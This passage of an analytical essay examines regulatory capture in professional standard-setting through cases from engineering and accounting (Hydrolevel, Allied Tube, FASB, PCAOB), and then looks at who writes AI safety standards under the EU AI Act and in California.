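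These categories sort people by commercial role, not profession. An engineer who works for a boiler manufacturer counts as a producer, one who works for a factory counts as a user, and a professor of engineering probably counts as general interest. All three may have learned the same methods and hold the same licence. A committee can therefore balance these roles and still consist entirely of engineers, so the rule protects much better against capture by firms than against capture by the profession.

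The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) adds two conditions that depend on committee members, who should fully disclose their personal interests and work in good faith towards a document that is fair to everyone.

### The letter about a fuel cut-off

If the water in a heating boiler falls too low, the boiler can overheat or explode. ASME's code therefore required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float that sank as the water did. In the mid-1960s, Hydrolevel began selling a device that used a fixed probe instead. Water in a boiler surges and bubbles, so it sometimes dropped briefly below the probe when the overall level was safe. Hydrolevel added a short delay so that these drops wouldn't shut off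 the fuel.

Early in 1971 Hydrolevel took an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that wrote and interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at the boiler insurer Hartford. The conglomerate ITT controlled Hartford and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

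James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay would meet the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice-president sent it. ASME's staff followed their usual routine and passed it to Hardin, the subcommittee's chairman, who then answered a question he had helped to write. He treated his answer as an "unofficial communication", so he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking its accuracy and sent it out on the society's stationery.

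Hardin warned in his reply that, with a time delay, the water might fall to a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. This didn't follow from the code, because a manufacturer could mount the probe higher so that the fuel would stop in time even with the delay. The code required a result, and Hardin's reply in effect banned one way of achieving it.

McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to say that Hydrolevel's device failed the ASME code. Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee, which voted to confirm part of the original reply. In June 1972 the main committee told Hydrolevel that the code didn't prohibit time delays, but it also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers continued to avoid Hydrolevel. ASME investigated after the Wall Street Journal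 reported the story in 1974, and cleared its officials without finding out that James had helped draft the enquiry. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial began it had sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage.

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, so ASME faced the jury alone. The trial court entered a judgment of about $7.5 million against the society, which an appeal court found excessive. ASME argued that it had neither approved Hardin's conduct nor gained from it. In 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three. Five justices relied on the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an organisation is liable for the acts of people who reasonably appear to speak for it. The letter had hurt Hydrolevel only because customers trusted ASME. The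 majority added that making a society liable only for acts it had approved would encourage it to know as little as possible about its volunteers.

Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He thought that damages on this scale could cripple nonprofit societies, and that ASME, which received at least 20,000 enquiries a year about the boiler code, might stop answering them. But ASME had already started publishing the enquiries and its answers, and the resulting review found a few answers that needed correcting.

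Hydrolevel is a clear case of capture by a firm. Proof of intent is usually hard to find, but here a McDonnell & Miller executive had recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" for the company's products. The executive cited a market share of more than 70 per cent as evidence of James's success. Engineers as a profession gained nothing from the letter, and most of ASME's 90,000 members can't have known about it.

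ANSI's balance rule would not have stopped the letter, because one man wrote it. Requiring the whole subcommittee to vote on interpretations might have stopped it, if other members had noticed the faulty reasoning. Hydrolevel got something like an appeal, but the final answer came more than 13 months after the letter, and James helped to write it. It would have been more useful to bar members from answering questions that affected their employers, and to publish each answer at once so that Hydrolevel could object before it lost its customers.

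### The packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which 25 states had adopted word for word by 1988 and another 19 with minor changes. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. A manufacturer of plastic conduit proposed adding its product, and one of the association's professional panels agreed. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

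The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies and sales agents to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people. Allied recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies and their allies spent more than $100,000 on memberships and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

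The manufacturer appealed to the association's board, which refused to overturn the vote because the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them.

A stricter voting rule would have made it easier for the steel companies to defeat the proposal. If all 230 recruits voted no, so did 164 other people. The table shows how many recruits the companies would have needed, in addition to those 164 opponents, to defeat the proposal's 390 supporters.

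| Share of votes needed for approval | "No" votes needed to block | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 390 | 226 |
| At least two-thirds | 196 | 32 |

Without the recruits, plastic conduit would have won with 70 per cent of the vote, enough under either threshold. A higher threshold, such as IAPMO's two-thirds majority, would not have helped because it favours the existing standard. Limits on the panel's membership would not have helped either, because the panel had already approved the product. The association needed to stop people from joining just to cast one vote, perhaps by making new members wait a year, or to leave technical decisions to the balanced committee. The agenda of a 2024 technical meeting consisted of amending motions certified in advance, and participants had a guide to conduct (NFPA, 2024).

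The steel companies had some scientific basis at the time for fearing that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes if a tall building caught fire, and the jury found that Allied had acted partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. But a concern about tall buildings was a poor reason to keep plastic conduit out of small ones in 1981. The association approved it for buildings of fewer than three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

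Allied's main defence was that it had been lobbying. American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that would ruin a rival. Allied argued that since governments adopted the code almost automatically, influencing the association was the most effective way to influence them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two, because no government had given the association official authority and many of its voters had money at stake. Allied had also organised the decisive votes itself, rather than just trying to persuade an independent decision-maker. It remained free to present its evidence to the association or lobby the states directly.

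Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the ruling would frighten honest experts. He warned that a steel manufacturer that argued in good faith that plastic was dangerous, and won, could face the same lawsuit and have to convince a jury of its motives. White thought legislators relied on these codes because people who made and sold the products helped to write them. The majority replied that its ruling covered interested parties who exercised decision-making power, not those who merely argued. That distinction is hard to apply because, on most standards committees, the same people argue and decide.

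The ruling also gave no compensation for losses that followed when governments made the code law. The jury awarded $3.8 million, to be tripled, only for sales lost because of the code's own reputation in the market. According to A&O Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington to Private Standard-Setting Organization*, a federal appeals court has since extended lobbying immunity to a private standards body, distinguishing harm that government action directly causes from harm caused by the standard's own effect on the market. Antitrust law may therefore offer the least protection when governments have made a standard law.

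Manufacturers, not the engineering profession, led this campaign. But any professional society that lets whoever turns up decide a technical question has the same weakness. A profession could exploit it for less money than the steel companies spent, because its members already belong to the society and don't need to be paid to protect their own work.

### The ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) did not need to recruit supporters to pass its rule against competitive bidding. Its code of ethics, as amended in 1964, forbade members to give a client any price information that would let the client compare engineers before choosing one. A client was supposed to choose by reputation and only then discuss the fee. If the client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

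The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. It argued that an economical design takes a lot of expensive testing and calculation, so an engineer who had won the job with a low bid would be tempted to skimp on that work and specify something wasteful or unsafe. The figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) make this argument more plausible. Engineering fees came to about 5 per cent of construction costs, but engineers' decisions directly determined 50 to 80 per cent of those costs. On a $10 million building, a client who bargained the fee down by a fifth would save $100,000. If the hurried design then raised the costs under the engineer's control by 2 per cent, the client would pay an extra $100,000 to $160,000 for construction.

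The Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a group of competitors could not justify suppressing competition by arguing that it was dangerous. Otherwise the makers of cars, drugs and aircraft parts could all claim the same exemption. The ban also applied to every project and client, however simple the work or experienced the client. Clients who cared more about quality than price could still choose an engineer by reputation, but the profession could not make every client do so.

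As a legal rule this is stricter than the later *Wilk* litigation, in which the AMA at least had the chance to show that its boycott was necessary for patients. It also leaves open the factual question of whether competitive bidding makes engineering less safe. The society's own conduct weakens its case, because until 1968 it let members bid for work in foreign countries where local law or custom required bidding, even though unsafe engineering is as dangerous abroad as at home. But Congress had directed federal agencies, in the Brooks Act, to choose engineers in much the way the society favoured. Legislators evidently saw some merit in the practice, and their judgement is more persuasive than the engineers' because they were acting for the government as a client.

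NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) records that the society deleted the ban after the ruling. Opinion among engineers changed more slowly. According to *Is Competitive Price Bidding for Professional Services Ethical?* (1995), the American Society of Civil Engineers was still debating the ethics of bidding 17 years later.

This is the plainest case of professional capture of the three, since the rule protected the fees of engineers in general. Fair procedure among engineers would not have prevented it, because the members shared an interest in the outcome and nobody had to pack a meeting or answer their own letter. ANSI's rules wouldn't normally cover a code of ethics. Even if they had, a committee of eight consulting engineers, eight clients and eight professors of engineering could have passed the ban with every client opposed, although one more vote against it would have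 stopped it.

### The critic of the yellow light

In 2013 a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught Mats Järlström's wife, and he challenged the ticket by questioning how long the yellow light lasted, according to Reason's *Judge Confirms*. Järlström had an engineering degree and worked on audio equipment, but had no Oregon engineering licence. He began to criticise the formula that the Institute of Transportation Engineers recommended for timing yellow lights. TheNewspaper.com's *Oregon* reports that he argued the formula made yellow lights dangerously short and red-light cameras more profitable.

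The formula for yellow lights allows a driver time to react, then assumes that a driver who is too close to stop will continue at the same speed. At 30 miles an hour, a driver who takes one second to react and then slows by 10 feet per second every second needs about 141 feet to stop. A car just inside that distance reaches the junction in 3.2 seconds if it keeps its speed, so the formula gives a yellow light of 3.2 seconds. But a driver who is turning has to slow down. If the car brakes at the same rate to 15 miles an hour and then holds that speed, it takes 4.3 seconds to cover the same distance, so the light is red for the last 1.1 seconds even though the driver has done nothing wrong.

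Järlström sent his criticism to Oregon's engineering board, among others. *Oregon Engineer Scores Win in Court* (Wilson, 2017), published by the law firm that represented him, reports that the board investigated him for two years and fined him $500. Engineers' accounts tend to focus on his use of the title. NSPE's *Federal Court Ruling Preserves “Professional Engineer” Designation* (2019), for example, describes the fine as a penalty for calling himself an engineer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al* (2018) shows that the board also punished him for critiquing the formula and sending his critiques to members of the public, which it considered practising engineering without a licence.

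He sued in April 2017 on free-speech grounds. The board admitted that it had violated his rights but resisted a broader ruling. In December 2018 the court ordered the board never to stop him from discussing traffic lights or calling himself an engineer (Wilson, 2019, *Oregon Engineer Wins Traffic-Light Timing Lawsuit*). NSPE stressed that the decision left the licensing law intact, so only licensed engineers may practise or call themselves professional engineers.

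The Institute of Transportation Engineers later accepted the substance of his criticism. Its 2020 guidelines included an extended formula, of the kind he had proposed, that gives turning drivers more time. The board's members had no obvious financial interest in short yellow lights and may have just applied a very broad law literally, so this doesn't mean that they had been protecting a formula they knew to be wrong. But the law let a profession fine an outsider for pointing out a real fault in one of its standards.

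ANSI's procedures depend on outsiders being free to object. A committee's promise to consider every comment means little if a licensing board treats technical comments from unlicensed people as an offence. Active supervision by a state official from outside the profession might have helped here, since the official would not need to understand traffic engineering to distinguish writing a letter about a formula from designing a traffic signal.

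## Accounting: whether moving rule-making outside the profession reduces its influence

When dentists or engineers dominate the board that writes their profession's rules, an obvious remedy is to give that work to an outside body. The United States has tried this twice with accountants. In 1973 a new private board replaced the profession's own committee on accounting standards, and in 2002 Congress created another board to write auditing standards and inspect the firms that use them.

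Accounting standards prescribe how a company reports its finances, such as when it must record a loss. Auditing standards prescribe how an outside accountant checks that report. Entry requirements determine who can become a certified public accountant (CPA), and states generally let only CPAs sign audits. Companies care most about accounting standards because these affect the profits they can report. Auditing standards matter more to auditors, who must do the work and may be sued if it goes wrong. Entry requirements affect accountants' pay and how easily firms can hire.

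### From the profession's committee to a separate board

The profession wrote accounting standards through the Committee on Accounting Procedure from 1959's predecessor period beginning in 1939, and through the Accounting Principles Board from 1959 (Zeff 2021, *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*). Critics complained that the committee hadn't reduced the number of alternative methods, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Principles Board*. The board usually had 18 part-time members and issued 31 opinions in 14 years, the society notes. All the members had to belong to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They kept their ordinary jobs, so a member might have to vote on a rule that his firm's largest client opposed.

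In 1971 the AICPA asked seven people, most of them from outside the profession, to suggest improvements in how accounting standards were set. *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* (Wheat, Biegler and colleagues, 1972) warned that people would continue to doubt whether part-time volunteers were free from client pressure. It proposed a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) of seven salaried, full-time members with no other business ties. Four would be CPAs from public practice, and a standard would need five votes. The four CPAs could not pass a standard by themselves, but any three of them could block one.

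The profession kept a good deal of power over appointments under this plan. Nine trustees would choose the board's members. One would be the AICPA's president, and the AICPA's directors would appoint the other eight, but they had to choose four of them from other organisations' nominees.

The FASB started work in 1973, and the SEC endorsed it that December. The SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board* shows that the board still relied on accountants for money and members. Before 2002, most of its donations came from accountants, a substantial amount from companies that prepare accounts, and very little from people who use them. Of the 43 members who had served by mid-2012, 18 came directly from accounting firms, as did all but one of the chairs.

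Companies also tried to gain control. In 1996, after a dispute over stock options, an association of corporate finance executives proposed changes that the SEC saw as an attempt to put the trustees under companies' influence. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, threatened to withdraw recognition from the board, and the trustees were reorganised so that most represented the public and users of accounts. Since 2002 the board has been funded mostly by a compulsory fee on companies that issue securities, so accounting firms and companies cannot punish it by giving less.

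### The goodwill rule

In *Political Standards* (2015), the accounting scholar Karthik Ramanna examined who influences accounting rules. He concluded that the evidence "suggests special-interest capture of the accounting rule-making process" (quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter, *Corporate Accounting System Has Been Captured by Special Interests New Book Charges*).

Ramanna's main example in *Thin Political Markets* (2015) is goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its assets minus its debts. He imagines someone paying $100,000 for a coffee shop with assets of $75,000 and debts of $30,000. The shop's net assets are $45,000, so the goodwill is $55,000.

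In the 1990s companies could account for a merger in two ways. Under the purchase method they recorded the goodwill and charged part of it against profit every year. Under pooling they recorded no goodwill, which made later profits look higher. They were supposed to use pooling only if a deal met certain criteria, but some arranged their deals to qualify. Ramanna (2007), in *The Implications of Unverifiable Fair-Value Accounting*, cites an estimate that AT&T paid at least $50 million to qualify for pooling when it bought the computer company NCR.

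In September 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and make companies write off all goodwill within 20 years. About 60 per cent of the companies that commented wanted to keep pooling. Both houses of Congress held hearings, and 13 senators asked the board to wait. In May 2000 the board heard from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and three large accounting firms, and in September it heard from Merrill Lynch and Cisco, which often bought other companies. These visitors favoured reducing goodwill only when managers estimated that it had lost value. In June 2001 the FASB abolished pooling but adopted the visitors' approach to goodwill.

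A simplified example shows how much this helped companies that make acquisitions. Suppose a division has net assets of $200 million on its books but is worth $400 million. Its parent company pays $300 million for a rival with net assets of $200 million, puts it in the same division, and records the extra $100 million as goodwill. If the company expected the benefits to last ten years, the 1999 proposal would have cut its reported profit by $10 million a year. Under the 2001 rule, it records no loss unless the whole division is worth less than its book value.

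Now suppose the merger fails and the rival turns out to be worth only its net assets.

| Millions of dollars | Just after the merger | After the merger fails |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the old business | 400 | 400 |
| Value of the rival | 300 | 200 |
| Value of the whole division | 700 | 600 |
| Book value of the division | 500 | 500 |
| Loss the company must record | 0 | 0 |

The goodwill has lost all its value, but the old business has enough unrecorded value to hide the loss. Managers also provide the estimates of what each division is worth, which outsiders can't easily check.

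Ramanna found that companies with more room for this kind of discretion were more likely to support the rule. He also found that the 43 members of Congress who pressed the board over pooling had received, on average, 13.4 per cent of their political action committee money from groups that favoured pooling, compared with 8.9 per cent for other members. He doesn't claim that the donations bought their positions, since companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Ramanna and Ross Watts later found that, among companies whose goodwill had very probably lost value, only 31 per cent recorded a loss.

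Whether this was regulatory capture depends partly on whether annual write-offs would have served investors better. Those write-offs are also arbitrary, because nobody knows how long the benefits of a merger will last. Some researchers have found that goodwill write-offs under the new rule were associated with lower share returns, and concluded that the write-offs gave investors useful information. Ramanna replies that these studies ignore companies that should have recorded a loss and didn't. Even so, the evidence of capture is stronger than in the dispute over waterless urinals, because the rule changed in the direction companies had lobbied for, and those with the most to gain were the most likely to support it.

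Ramanna calls this a thin political market. Few people understand the issue, most of the people who understand it have money at stake, and the public isn't paying attention. He doubts that outside experts can solve the problem, because accounting professors, for example, don't learn what auditors learn from doing audits. The FASB's members had given up their other jobs, but they still had to ask investment banks how mergers worked.

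### What the auditors wanted

Accounting firms supported the goodwill rule even though auditors would have to certify estimates they couldn't verify and might face lawsuits over them. Ramanna's explanation is that the firms also influenced auditing standards. One of these, SAS 101, gave auditors broad protection from liability for such estimates if they followed a set procedure. Ernst & Young didn't oppose using the estimates when it commented on the rule in 2001. When shareholders later sued the firm over a client's goodwill, its lawyers successfully argued that such estimates were "inherently judgmental". However, SAS 101 came out in 2003, so in 2001 the firms could at most have hoped for its protection.

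Large auditors don't generally seem to lobby for whatever their clients want. *Lobbying on Accounting Standards by Auditors*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, summarises their study of the firms' letters on nearly every FASB standard from 1973 to 2006. In periods with more lawsuits against auditors and more SEC enforcement, the firms were more likely to complain that a proposal would make accounts less reliable. The researchers found no evidence that clients' preference for flexible rules influenced the letters. This is only limited evidence against client capture, because the letters are public and a firm that wanted to help a client could do so at a private meeting.

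The backgrounds of the FASB's members also mattered, though not in the way a theory of professional capture would predict. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) compared 149 proposals from 1973 to 2007 with the previous jobs of the members in office at the time. It found no clear link between the share of members who had come from auditing, about 40 per cent on average, and the kind of standard the board proposed.

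The share of the board's members from investment banking and investment management rose from zero in the mid-1990s to just under 30 per cent in 2007. When that share was higher, auditors were more likely to describe the board's proposals as less reliable but more relevant to investors, partly because these members tended to propose fair values, which are estimates of what something is worth now. The result is tentative because the study covered only 39 members, and finance's growing political influence may explain both the appointments and the standards.

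### Auditing standards after Enron

The AICPA kept control of auditing standards for almost thirty years after it gave up accounting standards. From 1977, the large firms also checked one another through peer review. A Public Oversight Board supervised these reviews, but the profession funded the board.

Enron's collapse exposed the weakness of this arrangement. In 2000 the company paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on the audit. Enron went bankrupt that December. Within weeks, Deloitte completed its peer review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

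Enron had the same kind of influence over Andersen that investment banks later had over the credit rating agencies. Peer review should have protected against this, but a firm has little reason to be harsh with rivals it expects to review it one day. Professional control therefore made clients' capture of their auditors harder to detect.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the job of setting audit standards for public companies to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private body under the SEC. Exactly two of its five full-time members must be current or former CPAs, and a CPA can be chair only after at least five years away from practice. The SEC appoints the members and approves the board's budget and standards. A compulsory fee pays for most of the board's work, so a company cannot threaten to withdraw its funding. The board inspects audit firms every year if they have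 more than 100 public-company clients, and at least every three years if they have fewer.

The Act also made a committee of the company's directors, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. But the company still pays for its audit and can change auditors.

Accountants can't outvote the other members of the PCAOB, but the board could not start without their work. In April 2003 it adopted the AICPA's existing auditing standards, including SAS 101, as a temporary measure, and some stayed in force for about twenty years.

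### Whether inspections improved audits

The more investors trust a company's accounts, the more its share price should move when profits are unexpectedly good or bad. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used this to test the effect of PCAOB inspections. The PCAOB didn't start inspecting every auditor at once, and companies' financial years end in different months, so they could compare companies that came under the system earlier with those that came under it later. Share prices responded significantly more strongly to earnings news once the inspections began. This is good evidence that investors trusted audited accounts more, but it doesn't directly show that the accounts had become more accurate.

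In 2011, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 public clients each had left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. On average, those that left had been worse than those that stayed, and the auditors that replaced them were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. The Act imposed other costs on small firms, however, so inspections may not explain every departure.

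Their 2017 study followed the same audit firms over time, which helps rule out the explanation that some firms were simply better than others. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls (a company's own checks against error and fraud), the firm responded by reporting more clients for weak controls. More of these reports concerned companies whose accounts were wrong, so the auditors were not just being cautious. Audit fees also rose, as a self-serving profession would want, but clients' investors seem to have got better audits in return.

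Not all the evidence favours the change. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that companies seemed to learn less about the quality of audit firms from PCAOB reports than they had from peer reviews. One likely reason is that the Act keeps the board's criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

PCAOB inspectors need to understand audits, so audit firms are the obvious place to recruit them. Staff can also move the other way. In 2015, after poor inspection results, KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired a PCAOB employee named Brian Sweet. He brought confidential information about which audits the board planned to inspect, and a contact who still worked there later supplied more. KPMG staff went back over some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak to the authorities in 2017. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty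 to settle SEC charges over its use of the information and over cheating in staff training exams.

KPMG didn't change any auditing standard, so the leak was evasion of the rules rather than capture of them. But it depended on people moving between the board and the firms, and limits on how many board seats accountants can hold don't prevent that.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 a House committee voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The board's chair left that July. According to SEC (2026), the board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before, and the chair's pay is 52 per cent lower.

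A week after it approved the budget, the SEC (2026) named a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Logothetis had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, now EY, where he was the lead partner for several of its largest clients. He retired in 2019, so he satisfies the five-year rule.

Logothetis wants to change how the board supervises firms, starting with QC 1000, its standard on their internal quality control. The board had already delayed the standard when he told staff to ask the public which of its requirements might be unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). The standard is due to take effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*, 2026). According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the SEC has approved amendments to it, and inspectors will spend less time on individual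 audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control.

Peer reviewers also judged firms' quality-control systems, and they passed Andersen. An inspector who studies such a system may learn why a firm keeps making the same mistake. But a firm can ignore well-written procedures, and the inspector can find that out only by reading its audit files.

Investors may also have less influence. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. But the board has asked for public comments on its agendas for the first time, and revised the agendas afterward, according to *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026). The effect will depend on who comments, and accounting firms are much more likely to do so than small shareholders.

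These changes show more clearly that a board that depends on one agency for its members and budget can change direction whenever that agency does. They don't prove that auditors have captured the board. Companies have as much reason to welcome the changes, since the fee they and brokers pay fell by $68.9 million, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has described that fee as a tax. The SEC is also hiring a new group to pursue violations of auditing standards, and the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that it may become the main enforcer against auditors. That wouldn't obviously help the firms, because the PCAOB has to keep its cases confidential until they end and the SEC does not.

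### The 150-hour rule

The states, not the FASB or the PCAOB, decide who can become an accountant, and their licensing boards consist mostly of CPAs. A bachelor's degree usually takes about 120 credit hours. Florida began to require 150 in the 1980s, and in 1988 the AICPA's members voted to require the same of people who joined after 2000. Every state eventually adopted the requirement, which typically added a year of study for students but didn't apply to existing CPAs.

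Because states adopted the rule at different times, John Barrios (2022) could compare states that had adopted it with states that had not yet done so. The number of first-time candidates for the CPA examination fell by about 15 per cent. The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. CPAs who qualified under it did no better in the labour market than other CPAs and left public accounting at similar rates. Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter found that the number of new CPAs from minority groups fell by about 26 per cent, a larger drop than among other candidates.

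In Leland's model, a minimum standard helps buyers by removing the worst practitioners. The 150-hour rule mostly removed people who couldn't afford another year at college or didn't think it was worth the money. Barrios's measures might miss some benefits, such as better judgement in an unusual audit, but supporters of the rule have had decades to find them. Within accounting, these findings are the best evidence for Friedman's view of licensing.

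Friedman's view explains less well why the profession then helped to loosen the rule. In January 2025 Ohio's governor signed a law that lets people qualify with a bachelor's degree, two years of experience and a passing exam score. The AICPA had long defended the 150-hour requirement, but later that year it and the association of state boards added a similar route to their model law. More than twenty states had passed such reforms by the end of 2025, and others have followed in 2026.

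The profession changed its mind because firms couldn't find enough accountants. A CPA who works alone gains when fewer rivals qualify, but a large firm that hires hundreds of graduates a year has to pay more for them. Most candidates previously needed five years of college and one year of experience. The new route also suits employers because it replaces a year of college, which candidates pay for, with a second year of work at a firm. Accountants still have a strong influence on entry, but the large firms' need for staff now counts for more than individual members' interest in keeping numbers low.

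### Which influence survived

The accounting profession lost the most control over audits of public companies, where outsiders gained a majority of the board seats and the power to inspect auditors' work. The studies suggest that this improved audits. The profession also gave up its committee for setting accounting standards, but companies and banks gained much of the influence that accountants lost, and the large accounting firms sided with them on accounting for goodwill. A separate board may therefore reduce capture by the profession but leave more room for capture by companies and banks.

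Influence that comes from expertise has been much harder to remove. Congress limited accountants to two seats on the PCAOB, but the board still needs hundreds of people who can read an audit file, and most of them learned to do it at firms like KPMG.

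## Who writes AI safety standards and what gives them force

When the PCAOB started work, it could adopt auditing standards that accountants had already written. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI had far fewer existing standards to use. The European Union asked its standards bodies to write the missing rules, California passed laws on who can check AI systems, and the White House settled for voluntary promises from companies. These approaches leave the decisions to different people and have very different legal effects.

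| Route | Who writes the rules | Who decides | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | Experts from companies, consultancies, universities, public bodies and civil society | National standards bodies vote, then the European Commission accepts or rejects | Presumption of conformity |
| EU common specifications | European Commission | European Commission | Presumption of conformity |
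| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, with comments from developers and others | Each developer decides whether to sign | Signatories can use it to show compliance |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency, with advice from working groups | The agency approves verification organisations | None for developers that don't take part |
| California's AB 1405 | The legislature | The state registers auditors | Registered auditors must meet standards of independence |
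| White House accord | The White House and six companies | Each company | None |

### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and most of its duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. The Act states these duties in broad terms. For example, a company must reduce its system's risks until the remaining risks are "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

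Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing Europe's AI safety standards. Their members are the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the text. Once a draft is ready, anyone in a member country can comment on it, even without belonging to a national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. The national bodies then vote on the draft.

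A standard that passes the vote gains legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that its officials assess each finished standard and cite it only if it adequately reflects the Act. A company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity. National governments and the European Parliament can object to the standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

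For most high-risk systems, the company checks its own product against the requirements, with no outside assessor. Its staff can therefore help write the standard and later judge their own product by it.

JTC 21 is running late. According to *European standardization in flux* (2026), by the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge, it had 40 standards published or under development by November 2025, 31 of them meant to become harmonised standards. By February 2026 the Commission had cited none of the committee's standards for the AI Act. By then, its members had seen a new calendar that strictly limited the time for resolving comments, although the dates could still change. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). This gives the committee more time, but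 nobody has to meet those duties until then.

If the standards never arrive or are inadequate, the European Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity. Officials would then make the decision instead of the committee. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to do this, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. The power may still encourage JTC 21 to write something the Commission will accept, although the Commission's statement weakens that incentive.

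### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members, and a code of conduct restricts what they can reveal about one another. The best-known attempt to count them is *Bias baked in* (2025) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Observatory collected 143 names by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then adding people described as members in other people's posts and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages.

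| Type of organisation | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Not in these groups | 29 | 20% |

The Observatory concluded that companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the members it had found. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees among the members.

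Consultants sell their expertise, so they have more reason than most people to advertise that they help to write the AI Act's standards, though the Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online. Estimates of the committee's size also vary. The Commission told the Observatory that more than 200 experts took part, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 300, and Hennessy and Mügge cite one of over 1,000. The 143 people could therefore be most of the committee or about a seventh of it.

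JTC 21's own survey suggests otherwise. Its task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and the European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many members answered or who counted as independent.

The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's sample had described themselves as independent, 62 per cent of the sample would have counted as outside the corporations. Neither "independent" nor "corporate" is obviously the right label, because consultants don't have to say who pays them. Some of the Observatory's sources suspected that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultancies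 may also have their own interest in more elaborate standards, which create more demand for advice on how to follow them.

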